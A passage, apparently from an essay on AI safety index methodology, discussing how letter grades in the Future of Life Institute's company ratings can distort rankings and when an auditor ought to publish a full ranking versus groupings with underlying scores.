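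This is reassuring about the top and bottom of the index, but rounding to letter grades still matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute regards OpenAI as the leader, so a reader who cared only about that domain would put OpenAI first. The letter grades also place Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, contrary to the published ranking. With decimal scores for each domain, the order of that pair might also be undecided.

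An auditor can attract attention without inventing a full ranking, for instance by naming the companies that fail a minimum standard. The best argument for a full ranking is that people notice it, and a company can ignore six separate grades more easily than last place. Journalists may turn the grades into a ranking anyway, perhaps with worse weights than the auditor would have chosen.

An auditor should publish a full ranking only when the order holds under any weights a reasonable reader might choose and under the best and worst assumptions about missing answers, and would still hold if one reviewer changed their mind. Otherwise, it is better to publish groups of companies with the profiles behind them. The auditor can also release the scores in an editable spreadsheet, as the Leverhulme Centre did, so that readers who disagree with a judgement can change it and see how the results change.
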